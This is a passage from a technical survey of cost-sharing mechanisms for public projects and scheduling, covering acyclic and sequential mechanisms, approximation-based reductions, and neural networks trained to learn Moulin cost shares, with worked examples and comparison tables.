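Mehta and colleagues' mechanisms may make offers to several people at the same time. *Singleton Acyclic Mechanisms and their Applications to Scheduling Problems*, by Brenner and Schäfer, studies mechanisms that make offers to one person at a time. Each person's price is the amount they add to the cost of serving those ahead of them, and it never changes once offered.

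This suits scheduling, where users often make one another worse off. Suppose the cost of running users' jobs on one machine is the sum of their finishing times. Ten one-hour jobs finish after 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 hours, so the total cost is 55. Any one job alone would cost 1, so cross-monotonic prices collect at most 10, or 18% of the total. With n such jobs, the prices recover at most 2/(n + 1) of the cost.

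Brenner and Schäfer's mechanism schedules the shortest jobs first and charges each user their job's finishing time. Jobs that take one, two and three hours pay 1, 3 and 6, which covers the total cost of 10. If the owner of the two-hour job refuses to pay 3, the three-hour job finishes after four hours and pays 4. The mechanism stays truthful despite this lower price, because the owner of the three-hour job had not yet received an offer when the two-hour job dropped out.

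The mechanism also works with several identical machines. It covers the cost exactly, and its social cost is at most twice the optimum for any number of users. The factor of two comes from combining two schedules. If the machines run the jobs from both schedules in order of their original finishing times, a job that finished at hour five in one schedule may also have to wait for the jobs that finished by hour five in the other, so it finishes by hour ten. The logarithmic lower bound for truthful mechanisms does not apply because it relies on a single fixed cost that all users share.

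Finding the best schedule on several machines becomes hard when some jobs matter more than others. Ranking jobs by importance per hour gives a schedule that costs at most about 21% more than the minimum. Charging for that schedule gives a mechanism whose social cost is at most 2.42 times the optimum. If jobs arrive at different times and a single machine can interrupt them, the factor is 4, and the payments cover the cost exactly.

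Brenner and Schäfer prove a result that applies beyond scheduling. It uses an approximation algorithm and an order of offers in which removing someone never rearranges the people ahead of them. If the cost of the algorithm's solution never falls as people join in that order, charging each person the increase gives a weakly group-strategyproof mechanism that collects exactly the cost of its solution. For example, when the cost is the time at which the last job finishes, a well-known scheduling rule gives a mechanism that charges at most 4/3 of the minimum cost in total, compared with a factor of essentially 2 for Moulin mechanisms. The theorem does not cover algorithms that sometimes find a cheaper solution when another person joins.

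### From approximation algorithms to mechanisms

Georgiou and Swamy require only strategyproofness, which lets them build mechanisms from a much wider range of algorithms. The first part of their two-part method adds cost recovery to a truthful mechanism, such as VCG, that chooses a good group but collects too little.

1. Run the truthful mechanism to choose a provisional group.
2. Divide the cost of serving the group equally among its members.
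3. Remove everyone whose bid is below that share, and return to step 2 until nobody leaves.
4. Charge each remaining person the highest of the equal shares they faced and the price the original mechanism would have charged them.

The equal shares need not be cross-monotonic. Someone who stays until the end would also have stayed with a higher bid, so each person has a threshold that their own bid cannot affect, and Step 4 charges them that threshold. This works only if the provisional group stays the same whenever a winner changes their bid and still wins, a condition called no-bossiness. VCG satisfies it if ties are always broken the same way.

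The equal split adds at most H_n times the cost of the provisional group to the social cost, for the same reason as in the equal-share mechanism. Starting from VCG, this gives a strategyproof mechanism that always covers its cost and has a social cost of at most (1 + H_n) times the optimum. It applies whenever adding people never lowers the cost. Because of the logarithmic lower bound for public projects, no general method can improve this guarantee by more than a constant factor.

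The mechanism's main drawback is that it may collect more than the cost. Suppose it costs 2 to connect Mona, 9 to connect Nils and 10 to connect both, and each values the connection at 10. VCG would serve both, charging Mona 1 and Nils 8. The equal share is 5, and each pays the larger of the two amounts, so Mona pays 5 and Nils pays 8, for a total of 13. Mona would pay less if she arranged her own connection for 2.

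Georgiou and Swamy correct this for subadditive costs, where serving two groups together never costs more than serving them separately. Before splitting the cost, the revised mechanism identifies people who would cost less than the equal share if served alone and offers them that stand-alone cost as their price. Mona now pays 2 and Nils pays 9. Together they still pay 1 more than the connection costs, and a coalition could have reason to leave. Georgiou and Swamy do not, in general, bound the revenue by a fixed multiple of the cost, but they show that for many problems the payments plus the value lost by those excluded are within a factor of order log n of the optimal social cost.

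VCG is often too slow to compute, so the second part of the method replaces it with an approximation algorithm. The designer first solves a linear program that relaxes the problem by allowing fractional decisions, such as building half a pipe or rejecting a third of a person. The mechanism rejects everyone whom this solution rejects even partly, and uses the approximation algorithm to serve everyone else. The total value of the people it rejects is at most the relaxed optimum. If the algorithm's solution costs at most ρ times the relaxed optimum, the social cost is therefore at most ρ + 1 times the true optimum. The mechanism is also truthful and satisfies no-bossiness, so the designer can use it as the starting point for the equal split.

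For Steiner trees, the combined method covers the full cost and has a social-cost bound of order log n, which improves on the order log² k bound of Moulin mechanisms. It also gave the first such guarantees for networks that need several independent routes between users and for scheduling on machines that run at different speeds for different jobs.

It is unclear how much of this improvement requires giving up protection against coalitions. Georgiou and Swamy credit Yvonne Bleischwitz and co-authors with mechanisms that, for all subadditive costs, remain weakly group-strategyproof while balancing the budget exactly and achieving a social-cost bound of order log n, but these mechanisms may take too long to compute.

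### Several services at once

Mehta and colleagues extend acyclic mechanisms from all-or-nothing services to services with several levels, such as connections to one, two or three facilities in case some fail. Each extra level must be worth no more to a user than the one before. The mechanism offers the levels separately, and someone who refuses a level keeps the lower ones but can no longer get that level or any above it.

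Dobzinski and Ovadia allow people to value any combination of services differently. A club member, for example, might want the gym only if the pool is included. Their Potential Mechanism runs VCG with a larger number, called the potential, in place of the true cost. When a person joins the group, the potential increases by that person's Shapley price in the enlarged group. For a screening that costs 60, the potential is 60 for one person, 60 + 30 = 90 for two and 60 + 30 + 20 = 110 for three.

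VCG charges each person at least the amount they add to the cost function it uses. Here, that amount is the person's Shapley price. Shapley prices add up to the true cost, so the payments always cover it, but they can exceed it. Suppose two people each value the screening at 50. Under this cost function, serving both gives a surplus of 100 − 90 = 10, which is better than serving one or neither. Each person adds 10 to the surplus, so each pays 50 − 10 = 40, and the organisers collect 80 for a screening that costs 60. Equal sharing would charge them 30 each.

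The two could also gain by colluding. If both bid 100, each pays 30 and saves 10. The Potential Mechanism is therefore not even weakly group-strategyproof, although it is strategyproof.

Dobzinski and Ovadia prove that the mechanism's social cost is at most H_n times the optimum for submodular costs and 2H_n times the optimum for subadditive costs, whatever combinations of services people want. They also prove that payments total at most H_n times the cost in three cases with submodular costs: when there are only two people, when each service is worth more alongside the others, and when both values and costs depend only on how many services each person gets. Outside these cases, payments can exceed the cost by a factor proportional to the number of people, even if each person wants only one service.

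*Cost Sharing over Combinatorial Domains* (Birmpas, Markakis and Schäfer, 2019) returns to rising prices with an iterative ascending mechanism that starts by assigning everyone to every service. In each round, everyone whose choice is not yet final picks the combination of services they like best at current prices. The person who picks the fewest services receives them and gives up the rest, and the mechanism then updates the prices.

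Suppose a gym costs 30 and a pool costs 60, however many people use them. Three people are interested, and each cares only about how many of the two they get.

| Person | Value of one service | Extra value of the second |
|---|---|---|
| Olga | 15 | 5 |
| Pete | 40 | 32 |
| Quinn | 50 | 35 |

At the opening prices of 10 for the gym and 20 for the pool, Olga wants only the gym, while Pete and Quinn want both. Olga has picked the fewest services, so she gets the gym for 10 and leaves the pool. The pool now costs Pete and Quinn 30 each, and both still want it. Pete and Quinn each pay 40 in total, and the three payments add up to 90, the full cost of both services.

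Cross-monotonicity requires that a user's price never fall when others leave, whatever the group of users. Birmpas and colleagues require this only along the sequence of departures that actually occurs, which they call the trace. Their mechanism charges each remaining user the highest cost per person reached so far. Suppose that without Olga a smaller pool costing 34 would be enough. The cost per person would fall from 20 to 17, but Pete and Quinn would still pay 20 each. The prices would be trace-monotonic, but the mechanism would collect 40 for a pool that costs 34.

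The mechanism is weakly group-strategyproof if people care only about how many services they get and each extra one is worth no more than the last. Under these conditions, anyone who finishes later takes all the services chosen by those who finished earlier, so the earlier prices stay fixed. If the cost of each service also depends only on the number of users and is submodular, the budget balances exactly and the social cost is at most H_n times the optimum. The Potential Mechanism has the same bound on social cost in this case but may overcharge. Birmpas and colleagues did not find a way to extend the method to people who want specific combinations, such as the pool with the gym or neither.

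The sequential mechanism, which goes back to Moulin, can handle such preferences. People choose in a fixed order, and each can take any combination of services by paying what that combination adds to the cost so far. The mechanism is weakly group-strategyproof and balances the budget exactly, but for subadditive costs in general its social cost can be n times the optimum. The screening at which five people each refused to pay the full 60 is an example of this inefficiency.

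The sequential mechanism does much better when people cannot save much by sharing. Suppose every package in a set-cover problem costs the same and serves at most three users. Serving a group then costs at least a third of what its members would cost separately, and the mechanism never charges anyone more than their stand-alone cost. Birmpas and colleagues show that its social cost is therefore at most three times the optimum, however many users there are, whereas the acyclic mechanism's guarantee for set cover weakens as the number of users grows. However, the sequential mechanism needs exact minimum costs, which may take too long to compute in a large problem.

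In each pair of guarantees in the table, the first figure is the share of the cost that the payments cover, and the second is the bound on social cost as a multiple of the optimum. For Moulin mechanisms, both figures are the best possible, at least up to a constant factor. A dash marks problems with several services, which ordinary Moulin mechanisms do not handle.

| Problem | Moulin mechanisms: at best | Alternative | Alternative's guarantee | Incentive property |
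|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex cover | order 1/k^(1/3); order k^(1/3) | Acyclic (Mehta and colleagues) | 1/2; H_k + 2 | Weakly group-strategyproof |
| Set cover | order 1/√k; order √k | Acyclic (Mehta and colleagues) | 1/H_k; 2H_k | Weakly group-strategyproof |
| Facility location | 1/3; order log k | Acyclic (Mehta and colleagues) | 62%; order log k | Weakly group-strategyproof |
| Steiner tree | 1/2; order log² k | Reduction (Georgiou and Swamy) | Full cost or more; order log n | Strategyproof |
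| Total finishing time, identical machines | order 1/n; order n | Singleton acyclic (Brenner and Schäfer) | Exact; 2 | Weakly group-strategyproof |
| Several services, submodular costs | – | Potential Mechanism (Dobzinski and Ovadia) | Full cost or more; H_n | Strategyproof |
| Several services, submodular costs, only numbers matter | – | Iterative ascending (Birmpas and colleagues) | Exact; H_n | Weakly group-strategyproof |
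| Several services, subadditive costs | – | Sequential (Birmpas and colleagues) | Exact; n | Weakly group-strategyproof |

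## How a neural network learns cost shares

The guarantees for equal sharing and its rivals hold whatever people's values are. An organiser who has put on many screenings may know something about those values, such as what fraction of people would pay 20 for a ticket. A probability distribution over people's values is called a prior, and a designer who has one can look for the mechanism that does best on average. *Mechanism Design for Public Projects via Neural Networks* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) trains a network to find such a mechanism for an excludable public project. In this early, small-scale work, the largest experiment had ten people and took about three hours on a laptop processor.

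The project costs 1, and each person's value is an independent draw from the same known distribution between 0 and 1. The network is trained to maximise either the expected number of people served or their expected welfare. Wang (2022), in *Machine Learning Approaches to Automated Mechanism Design for Public Project Problem*, argues for automating mechanism design because public projects vary too much for one rule to suit them all, and designing a rule for each by hand is laborious.

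### Why the search can stay inside Moulin's family

A theorem by Ohseto (2000), in *Design of Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, narrows the set of rules the network has to search. It concerns "largest unanimous" mechanisms, which serve the largest group whose members all accept their shares of the project's cost. Ohseto requires the shares to be cross-monotonic, so these are Moulin mechanisms for a single fixed cost, which may be split unequally.

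Suppose a mechanism is strategyproof, balances the budget exactly, never leaves a truthful person worse off than staying out, and meets two technical conditions, demand monotonicity and access independence. Ohseto proves that some largest unanimous mechanism then leaves everyone at least as well off, whatever their values. Demand monotonicity requires that everyone already served stays served if nobody's value falls, and that the served group stays the same if the values of those served do not fall and the values of the others do not rise. Access independence requires that each person has some value high enough to guarantee service and some value low enough to rule it out, regardless of what others report.

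The screening that costs 60 shows why the shares must be cross-monotonic. Suppose Ana would pay 40 if she attended with Ben and Cara, but only 30 if she attended with Ben alone. When all three have high values, all three attend and Ana pays 40. If Ana's value then drops to 35, she and Ben would both gain by attending as a pair, so under Ohseto's conditions the mechanism must serve at least the two of them. But strategyproofness means Ana's price cannot depend on her own bid, so she would still have to pay 40, which is more than the screening is worth to her.

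Moulin reached a similar conclusion for all submodular costs by assuming that no coalition can gain from misreporting its values. Ohseto assumes only that no individual can, and relies heavily on demand monotonicity for the rest of the result. Ohseto's theorem doesn't cover the adjusted equal-share rule that Massó and colleagues proposed for three people, because that rule sometimes collects more than the cost and can drop someone when values rise.

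The original mechanism and the one that dominates it can differ only when somebody's value exactly equals their share. With a continuous prior this has probability zero, so a designer who cares about average performance loses nothing by searching only among Moulin mechanisms, provided the two technical conditions are acceptable. The family is still large. A mechanism for ten people has 5,120 shares. Each group's shares must add up to 1, which leaves the designer 4,097 to choose, subject to cross-monotonicity.

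### Why any gain requires unequal treatment

Wang and colleagues credit *Voluntary cost sharing for an excludable public project* (Deb and Razzolini, 1999) with showing that only the equal-share mechanism remains if people with the same value must be treated the same. Within Ohseto's family, this is easy to prove. If each member of a group values the project at its full cost and everyone else values it at zero, the mechanism serves exactly that group. Its members all have the same value, so they must all pay the same. This is true for any group, so the only possible price list is an equal split.

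Outside that family, the answer depends on the side conditions. Deb and Razzolini show that any strategyproof mechanism that satisfies a condition they call voluntariness charges everyone it serves the same price, but equal sharing is only one of the mechanisms that meet both conditions. *Strategy-Proof Rules for an Excludable Public Good* also reports a symmetric, strategyproof rule that satisfies access independence but is not one of the "augmented serial" rules, a family related to equal sharing.

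A network that beats equal sharing must therefore charge some people more than others for reasons unrelated to their values. Suppose Ana and Ben each value the screening at either 65 or 25, with equal probability. Under equal sharing, both attend if both values are high, and one attends if only one value is high, so on average one person attends. Suppose instead that Ana pays 40 and Ben pays 20 when both attend, and anyone attending alone pays 60. Ben always accepts 20, so both attend whenever Ana's value is high. If her value is low, Ben attends alone when his value is high, which happens half the time. Average attendance rises to 1.25, and average welfare rises from 20 to 26.25.

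Ana can reasonably complain that she pays twice as much as Ben for the same seat. Tossing a coin for the two roles before anyone bids would at least give them equal chances of paying the lower price. Dobzinski and colleagues proved that equal sharing has the smallest worst-case loss among mechanisms with equal treatment. The gain from unequal shares does not contradict this result, because it is an average gain and comes from treating Ana and Ben differently.

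### From a group to its shares

The network takes a group as input and returns that group's shares. It has one input per person, set to 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, so (1, 0, 1) stands for Ana and Cara without Ben. Four fully connected layers of 100 nodes each turn these inputs into one raw number per person. The raw numbers can take any value, so another calculation converts them into valid shares.

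1. Subtract 1,000 from the raw number of anyone outside the group.
2. Apply the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each number and divides the results by their total.
3. Add 1 to the result for anyone outside the group.

If b is the group's code and NN(b) the list of raw numbers, the output is

OUT(b) = softmax(NN(b) − 1000(1 − b)) + (1 − b).

Suppose the raw numbers for (1, 0, 1) are 0.7, 3 and 0. Subtracting 1,000 from Ben's gives 0.7, −997 and 0. The exponentials are about 2.01, essentially zero, and 1. Dividing each by their total of 3.01 gives 0.67, 0 and 0.33, and adding 1 to Ben's entry gives (0.67, 1, 0.33). For a screening that costs 60, Ana would pay about 40 and Cara about 20.

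Ben pays nothing, and the 1 is only a placeholder. No share can exceed 1, so setting an absent person's entry to 1 means the entry never falls when that person leaves. This lets the program apply the same monotonicity test to every entry.

The test compares each group with the groups formed by removing one member. If b is the code for a group and b′ is the code after one removal, training adds a penalty of max(0, OUT(b) − OUT(b′)) for each person, multiplied by a large constant. For example, if Ana's share drops from 0.70 to 0.67 when Ben leaves, the penalty is 0.03 times that constant, but if her share rises or stays the same, there is no penalty.

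Some networks have monotonicity built in, including one that earlier researchers used for choosing locations. Wang and colleagues decided against this design because it is incompatible with softmax, which they use to make the shares add up to 1. For example, suppose all three raw numbers are 0 when everyone attends, so each person pays a third. When Ben leaves, Ana's raw number stays at 0 and Cara's rises to 3. Ana's share drops from 0.33 to 0.05 even though neither number has fallen, because softmax depends on the differences between the raw numbers.

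### What the design guarantees

Budget balance is exact, apart from rounding, because softmax makes every group's shares add up to 1 however badly the network is trained. Truthful bidders also cannot lose by taking part, because they pay only prices they have accepted.

Cross-monotonicity has no such guarantee. The penalty discourages violations during training, but some may remain, and then the mechanism may not be strategyproof. Like Elsa at the market, someone could gain by accepting a price above their value and paying less once another person leaves.

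The gain from such a lie is always less than the amount by which the price later falls, so a small violation creates only a small incentive to lie. Violations can add up, though, if the same person's price falls after several departures.

A designer can check every group to confirm that no remaining member's share falls when one person leaves. Checking single departures is enough, because any larger change in the group is a series of them. Ten people form 1,023 nonempty groups, which require 10 × 9 × 2⁸ = 23,040 comparisons, and a computer can make these almost instantly. If every comparison passes, the mechanism is exactly strategyproof, and also group-strategyproof, for all possible values. If some fail, the designer can use the same shares to calculate an upper bound on regret, the most that anyone could gain by misreporting.

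Wang and colleagues enforce the condition through the penalty, which does not guarantee that the finished network satisfies it. For small groups, however, their design makes a proof feasible because the number of possible groups is finite. The earlier auction networks they discuss estimate violations by sampling people's values, which are continuous and so cannot all be checked one by one. The number of groups still grows quickly with the number of people. Twenty people require about 100 million comparisons, and thirty require more than 230 billion.

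The mechanism could also repair a faulty list without retraining by charging each person served the highest price they were offered, as Georgiou and Swamy's general method does with equal shares. That would make it exactly strategyproof, but it would sometimes collect more than the cost.

### Making the offers outside the network

Gradient descent improves a network by calculating how a small change in each parameter would affect the objective. The number of people who attend is no use as an objective, because a slightly lower cost share usually changes nobody's decision, and when it does change one, the number jumps.

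One remedy is to replace each yes-or-no decision with a sigmoid, a smooth curve that runs from 0 to 1. However, a Moulin mechanism for ten people can take ten rounds, so the network would need ten stacked layers of sigmoids. Wang and colleagues found that this stacking made the gradients vanish and produced large numerical errors.

They use the fact that, in a strategyproof mechanism, other people's bids determine the price each person faces. The program picks one person i at random and draws values for everyone else from the prior. Ordinary code outside the network then works out what would happen if i accepted and what would happen if i refused. Let N₁ and N₀ be the numbers of people served in the two cases, p the share that i faces, and F(p) the probability that a value is below p. The expected number served is

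(1 − F(p)) · N₁ + F(p) · N₀.

Training treats N₁ and N₀ as constants. The network outputs the share p, and F is smooth, so gradient descent can compute how changing p would change the result.

In one of their examples, five people face equal shares, and the four other than i have values of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 0. If i accepts, four people pay 1/4 each. If i refuses, only the two with the highest values remain, and they pay 1/2 each. With values spread uniformly between 0 and 1, i accepts a price of 1/4 three-quarters of the time, so the expected number of people served is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 = 3.5. Lowering i's share by 0.01 would raise that expected number by 0.02, but the four shares must add up to 1, so somebody else's share would have to rise. Over many samples, training moves the cost towards the people and groups where a higher share drives away the fewest users.

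Wang and colleagues also tried singling out two people at a time, which worked about equally well but took longer per step. A version with a single sigmoid and no distribution function did noticeably worse. When the prior has no convenient formula, one can compute the gradients from a similar distribution that does.

### Starting from a hand-made mechanism

Training usually begins with the network learning to copy an existing mechanism, which gradient descent may then improve. Wang and colleagues used three such mechanisms as starting points.

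The first is equal sharing. The second makes one offer to each person in turn, based on how many people are left, how much money is still needed and how well the mechanism has done so far. It belongs to Ohseto's family, but it is not optimal because it cannot raise an earlier offer.

The third starting point, "myopic", calculates the best shares for each group size assuming that the project goes ahead only if everybody accepts, and ignores what could happen after a refusal. With Ana's and Ben's values of 65 or 25, it would choose something like 40 and 20, which both accept half the time, over the 30–30 split, which both accept only a quarter of the time. Because it treats each group size separately, someone with a large share in a group of three may have a small one in a pair. The myopic shares can therefore break cross-monotonicity, and the penalty has to correct them during training. Which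 starting point worked best varied with the number of people.

### Paying for earlier access

The network can only include people or exclude them. *Cost Sharing Public Project with Minimum Release Delay* (Guo, Goel and colleagues, 2023) covers projects that some people can start using later than others. Its main example is a group of firms that jointly buy information about a security flaw. Ideally every firm would get the information, including those that pay nothing, but then no firm would have a reason to pay, so the mechanism makes non-payers wait for it.

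Suppose the information is useful for one unit of time. If a firm values access for the whole period at v, gains access at time t and pays p, its utility is v(1 − t) − p. The designer wants to minimise either the longest delay or the total delay.

The simplest solution sets a deadline d. Firms use the ordinary equal-share mechanism to split the cost of access before the deadline, and access after it is free. Suppose four banks have values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, and the deadline is 0.8. Access before the deadline is worth 0.72, 0.64, 0.56 and 0.08 to them, so the first three pay a third each and get access immediately. The fourth, which would never get access under ordinary equal sharing, pays nothing and gets access at time 0.8.

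A bank receives the free period only if the other banks could have covered the cost without it. Otherwise, a bank could overbid on a purchase that would have failed, to get the free period.

In large groups, a short paid period can raise enough money. Guo and colleagues prove that with the best deadline, the expected longest delay approaches zero as the group grows, for any prior with a positive and reasonably smooth density. With 500 people and uniform values, a deadline of 0.01 keeps that delay just above 0.01. Equal sharing gives 0.63, because it excludes anyone whose value is below 1/500, and there is a 63% chance that the group includes at least one such person.

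For small groups, the search covers a wider family called sequential unanimous mechanisms. Each mechanism has a list of proposals that assign everyone a payment and a start time. It goes through the list in order and adopts the first proposal that everyone accepts. This is not strategyproof in general, since someone might reject an acceptable proposal to get a better one later. It is strategyproof if, for every person, neither the start time nor the price per unit of time ever falls from one proposal to the next, because then everyone prefers earlier proposals.

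The search uses an evolutionary method, starting with 200 mechanisms, each with one random proposal. Over 200 rounds, it swaps segments between lists, inserts worse offers and makes small random changes, favouring the half with the shortest delays. A strict version discards every mechanism that violates the ordering condition, so its results are provably strategyproof. A loose version discards only mechanisms in which it finds a profitable lie, testing 200 random sets of values in each round and 10,000 at the end. Guo and colleagues call the mechanisms that pass these tests only "probably" truthful.

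The table gives the expected total delay for five people, where lower is better.

| Distribution of values | Loose search | Strict search | Best single deadline | Separate deadlines | Equal sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 1.462 | 1.503 | 1.415 | 1.415 | 1.415 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), mostly near 0 or 1 | 2.279 | 2.120 | 1.955 | 1.955 | 1.955 |
| 0 or 1, equally likely | 1.146 | 1.867 | 2.106 | 1.711 | 2.523 |
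| 0 or 0.8, equally likely | 2.432 | 2.845 | 2.323 | 2.248 | 2.667 |

The loose search did far better than anything else when values were 0 or 1. In the other three rows, setting deadlines gave shorter delays than either search. Equal sharing is a sequential unanimous mechanism, so in the first two rows the loose search missed a better mechanism within the family it was exploring. Among mechanisms proven strategyproof, giving each person a separate deadline was at least as good as the strict search in every row. But finding those deadlines took an exhaustive search, which is practical only for very small groups.

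Choosing the deadline after seeing the bids would shorten delays but let people gain by lying. With values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.26 and 0.26, the shortest workable deadline is 0.625, and the first two people pay 0.5 each. If the second person reports 0.26 instead of 0.8, the deadline moves to about 0.96, all four share the cost, and that person pays only 0.25. Guo and colleagues propose a strategyproof variant that needs no prior. Under minor assumptions, its delay is within a constant factor of that of the manipulable rule.

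### Learning shares from sampled costs

All these methods assume that the designer knows the cost of serving every group. *Statistical Cost Sharing* (Balkanski, Syed and Vassilvitskii, 2017) studies how to divide costs when the designer has only a sample of groups and their costs. For example, a phone records how much power various combinations of apps used, but has no figure for combinations that never ran. The aim is to divide the total fairly among the apps, which don't bid and can't refuse their shares.

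One method looks for shares in the core, where no group pays more than it would cost to serve that group alone. It chooses shares that add up to the total cost and satisfy this condition for every group in the sample. A linear program can find such shares quickly whenever the core is not empty. With enough samples, the same shares will very probably satisfy the condition for a new group drawn from the same distribution. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to the number of participants, and halving the permitted failure rate roughly quadruples it.

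The guarantee covers most groups but not all. Balkanski and colleagues prove that even for submodular costs, no method using a reasonable number of random samples can ensure that every group pays less than about twice its own cost.

Shapley values are even harder to learn. The following example is adapted from one of their proofs. Suppose 40 people belong to two teams of 20. Serving anyone from the first team requires a machine that costs 1, and serving anyone from the second requires one that costs 100. The Shapley value charges each member of the first team 0.05 and each member of the second 5. If each person is in a sampled group with probability one-half, the chance that a group leaves out one of the teams entirely is about two in a million. Nearly every sampled group therefore costs 101, so a network cannot learn from the data which team is the expensive one.

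They show that the Shapley value can be approximated when costs have bounded curvature, meaning that a person never adds less to the cost than a fixed fraction of the cost of serving that person alone. For other cases they propose a substitute, the data-dependent Shapley value. It splits the cost of each sampled group equally among its members, then averages each person's shares over all samples, counting zero for groups the person was not in. It is easy to estimate, but in the example it would charge members of both teams about 2.5 each.

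Balkanski and colleagues distinguish their applications from cross-monotonic cost sharing with bids, and the two would be hard to combine. A Moulin mechanism needs prices for every group that might remain after refusals, but their core method finds shares only for the full group. Its statistical guarantee also applies to groups drawn from the same distribution as the data, while the people left after refusals are those with high values and may be quite unlike any group in the sample.

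### Work in 2025 and 2026

Little work on learned cost sharing seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Research on learned mechanisms has focused on auctions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, describes how networks have rediscovered known optimal auction rules and beaten strong baselines in settings where the best rule is unknown.

*Regularized Proportional Fairness Mechanism for Resource Allocation Without Money* (2025) builds a network around a classical allocation rule, much as Wang and colleagues built theirs around Moulin's, but its mechanism is only approximately resistant to misreporting. *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (2026) makes strategyproofness exact by using a network with monotonicity built in and basing each payment on the lowest bid that would have won. That network can also learn by imitating a teacher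 that is not strategyproof, because the guarantee comes from the network's structure. Its payments do not have to add up to the cost of serving a particular group, the requirement that led Wang and colleagues to use a penalty instead.

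## Learned cost shares scored against equal sharing

In their 2020 experiments, Wang and colleagues scored each mechanism separately on the expected number of people served and on expected welfare. As before, the project costs 1 and values lie between 0 and 1. Training often raised the expected number of people served but rarely raised expected welfare.

### When equal shares are the best shares

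The theory starts with a project that goes ahead only if everyone agrees to pay a fixed share. If two people split a cost of 1 and their values are independent and uniform on [0, 1], someone asked to pay c accepts with probability 1 − c. The project goes ahead 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time with equal shares and 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of the time with a 70–30 split.

Wang and colleagues prove that equal shares give the best chance of agreement, for any number of people, if the prior is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density is a concave function. This rules out priors with two separate peaks. Uniform, normal, exponential and logistic priors all qualify. The proof that equal shares also maximise welfare adds a condition called welfare-concavity, which requires the average gain of someone who accepts a price c to be a concave function of c. For uniform values this gain is (1 − c)/2, which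 is linear and therefore concave.

The same conditions make equal sharing optimal for two people when non-payers can be excluded from the project. If one refuses, the other would have to pay the full cost of 1, and the chance that they value the project that highly is zero.

With three people, a pair can still go ahead after one refusal, so the designer also has to consider how likely a single refusal is. An uneven split could make a single refusal more likely and so produce more pairs. Wang and colleagues rule this out by requiring that higher values never be more common than lower ones. Uniform and exponential priors meet this requirement, but a bell curve centred on 0.5 does not. For four people, they state the result only for uniform values.

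### Equal sharing against a computed ceiling

For larger groups, Wang and colleagues calculated an upper bound on what any Moulin mechanism for the project could achieve. Their program makes offers one at a time. It tracks how many people remain, how many of them are still waiting for an offer, how much money is still needed, and the total that those waiting have already shown they would pay. Many situations share the same four numbers, and the program always uses the most favourable one, so the bound can be higher than any Moulin mechanism could reach.

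In the table, the last column is a separate calculation from the stated priors. The other figures are Wang and colleagues' own.

| Prior and number of people | Served: equal sharing | Served: bound | Welfare: equal sharing | Welfare: bound | First-best welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 5 | 3.559 | 3.753 | 1.350 | 1.417 | 1.501 |
| Uniform, 10 | 8.915 | 8.994 | 3.938 | 4.037 | 4.000 |
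| Normal around 0.5, 5 | 4.988 | 4.993 | 1.492 | 2.017 | 1.500 |
| Normal around 0.5, 10 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 3.983 | 4.545 | 4.000 |
| Exponential, 5 | 2.799 | 3.038 | 0.889 | 0.928 | 1.097 |
| Exponential, 10 | 8.184 | 8.476 | 3.081 | 3.163 | 3.180 |
| Logistic around 0.5, 5 | 4.744 | 4.781 | 1.451 | 1.910 | 1.500 |
| Logistic around 0.5, 10 | 9.873 | 9.886 | 3.957 | 4.487 | 4.000 |

In every row, equal sharing serves at least 92% as many people as the bound allows, so a network could improve on it only slightly for these priors.

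Some of the welfare bounds are higher than the first-best, which is the welfare a planner who knew every value could achieve. Five people with values near 0.5 have a total value of about 2.5 and a first-best of only about 1.5, so a bound of 2.017 is no use for judging a mechanism that has to rely on bids. Equal sharing's 1.492 is more than 99% of the first-best. The bound is also above the first-best for both logistic rows, for ten normal values and, slightly, for ten uniform ones.

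The excess seems to come from the program's last step, which divides the cost among the final group in whichever way gives the most welfare, without checking that those people would have accepted those prices. For values near 0.5, that division charges one person the full cost of 1 and the other four nothing, although nobody with a value near 0.5 would agree to pay 1. The formula treats the payer as someone who values the project at 1 and so loses nothing, while the other four keep 0.5 each, for a total of 2.

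Wang and colleagues say that equal sharing does relatively worse on welfare under the normal and logistic priors. Measured against the first-best, however, it does better under those priors. With five people, equal sharing achieves 99% of first-best welfare for normal values and 97% for logistic values, compared with 90% for uniform and 81% for exponential values. For uniform and exponential values, the bound is low enough to be informative, and equal sharing reaches about 95% of that bound.

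### The same scores as social cost

Wang and colleagues do not report social cost, but it equals everyone's total value minus the welfare achieved. Five uniform values add up to 2.5 on average, so equal sharing's expected social cost is 2.5 − 1.350 = 1.150.

The optimal social cost is 1, except when the five values add up to less than 1 and building nothing is better. This exception lowers the expected optimal cost to 1 − 1/720, or about 0.999. Equal sharing's expected social cost is therefore about 1.15 times the optimum.

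The worst-case guarantee for five people is a much larger factor, 2.28, because it covers all possible values. Equal sharing approaches that factor only when the values lie just below 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. If five values are drawn uniformly, the chance that they fall within 0.05 below those five points, one at each, is about 1 in 27,000. Equal sharing serves most people far more often than that. By direct calculation, it serves all five people 33% of the time, four 32% of the time and nobody 10% of the time.

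A good average under one prior may not hold under another, though. Dobzinski and colleagues also drew values independently from a single prior for their lower bound, and under that prior the average social cost of every truthful mechanism grows with the logarithm of the group's size.

Equal sharing also looks further from perfect after the conversion. The welfare bound of 1.417 means no choice of shares could bring the expected social cost below 1.083. The expected social cost of equal sharing exceeds the first-best by 0.151, and better shares might remove up to 0.067 of that, a little under half. It is unknown whether they could remove that much, because the bound may be loose.

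Average and worst-case scores can rank mechanisms in opposite orders. Wang reports that, in simulations of the release-delay problem, a mechanism designed for its worst-case guarantee had much longer average delays than equal sharing.

### Two-peaked values and the number served

Wang and colleagues trained their networks on priors with two peaks. Their motivating example is a bike lane, which benefits cyclists directly and other road users indirectly. In the main tests, each person's value is equally likely to come from a peak around 0.15 or one around 0.85, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. This prior is not log-concave, so the theorems' guarantees for equal sharing do not apply.

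Suppose three people's values are drawn from this prior. Equal sharing charges each person a third of the cost, which almost no low-value person will pay, so all three accept only about 14% of the time. If the mechanism instead charges one person 0.72 and the other two 0.14 each, most high-value people accept the large share and more than half of low-value people accept the small one. All three then accept about 28% of the time.

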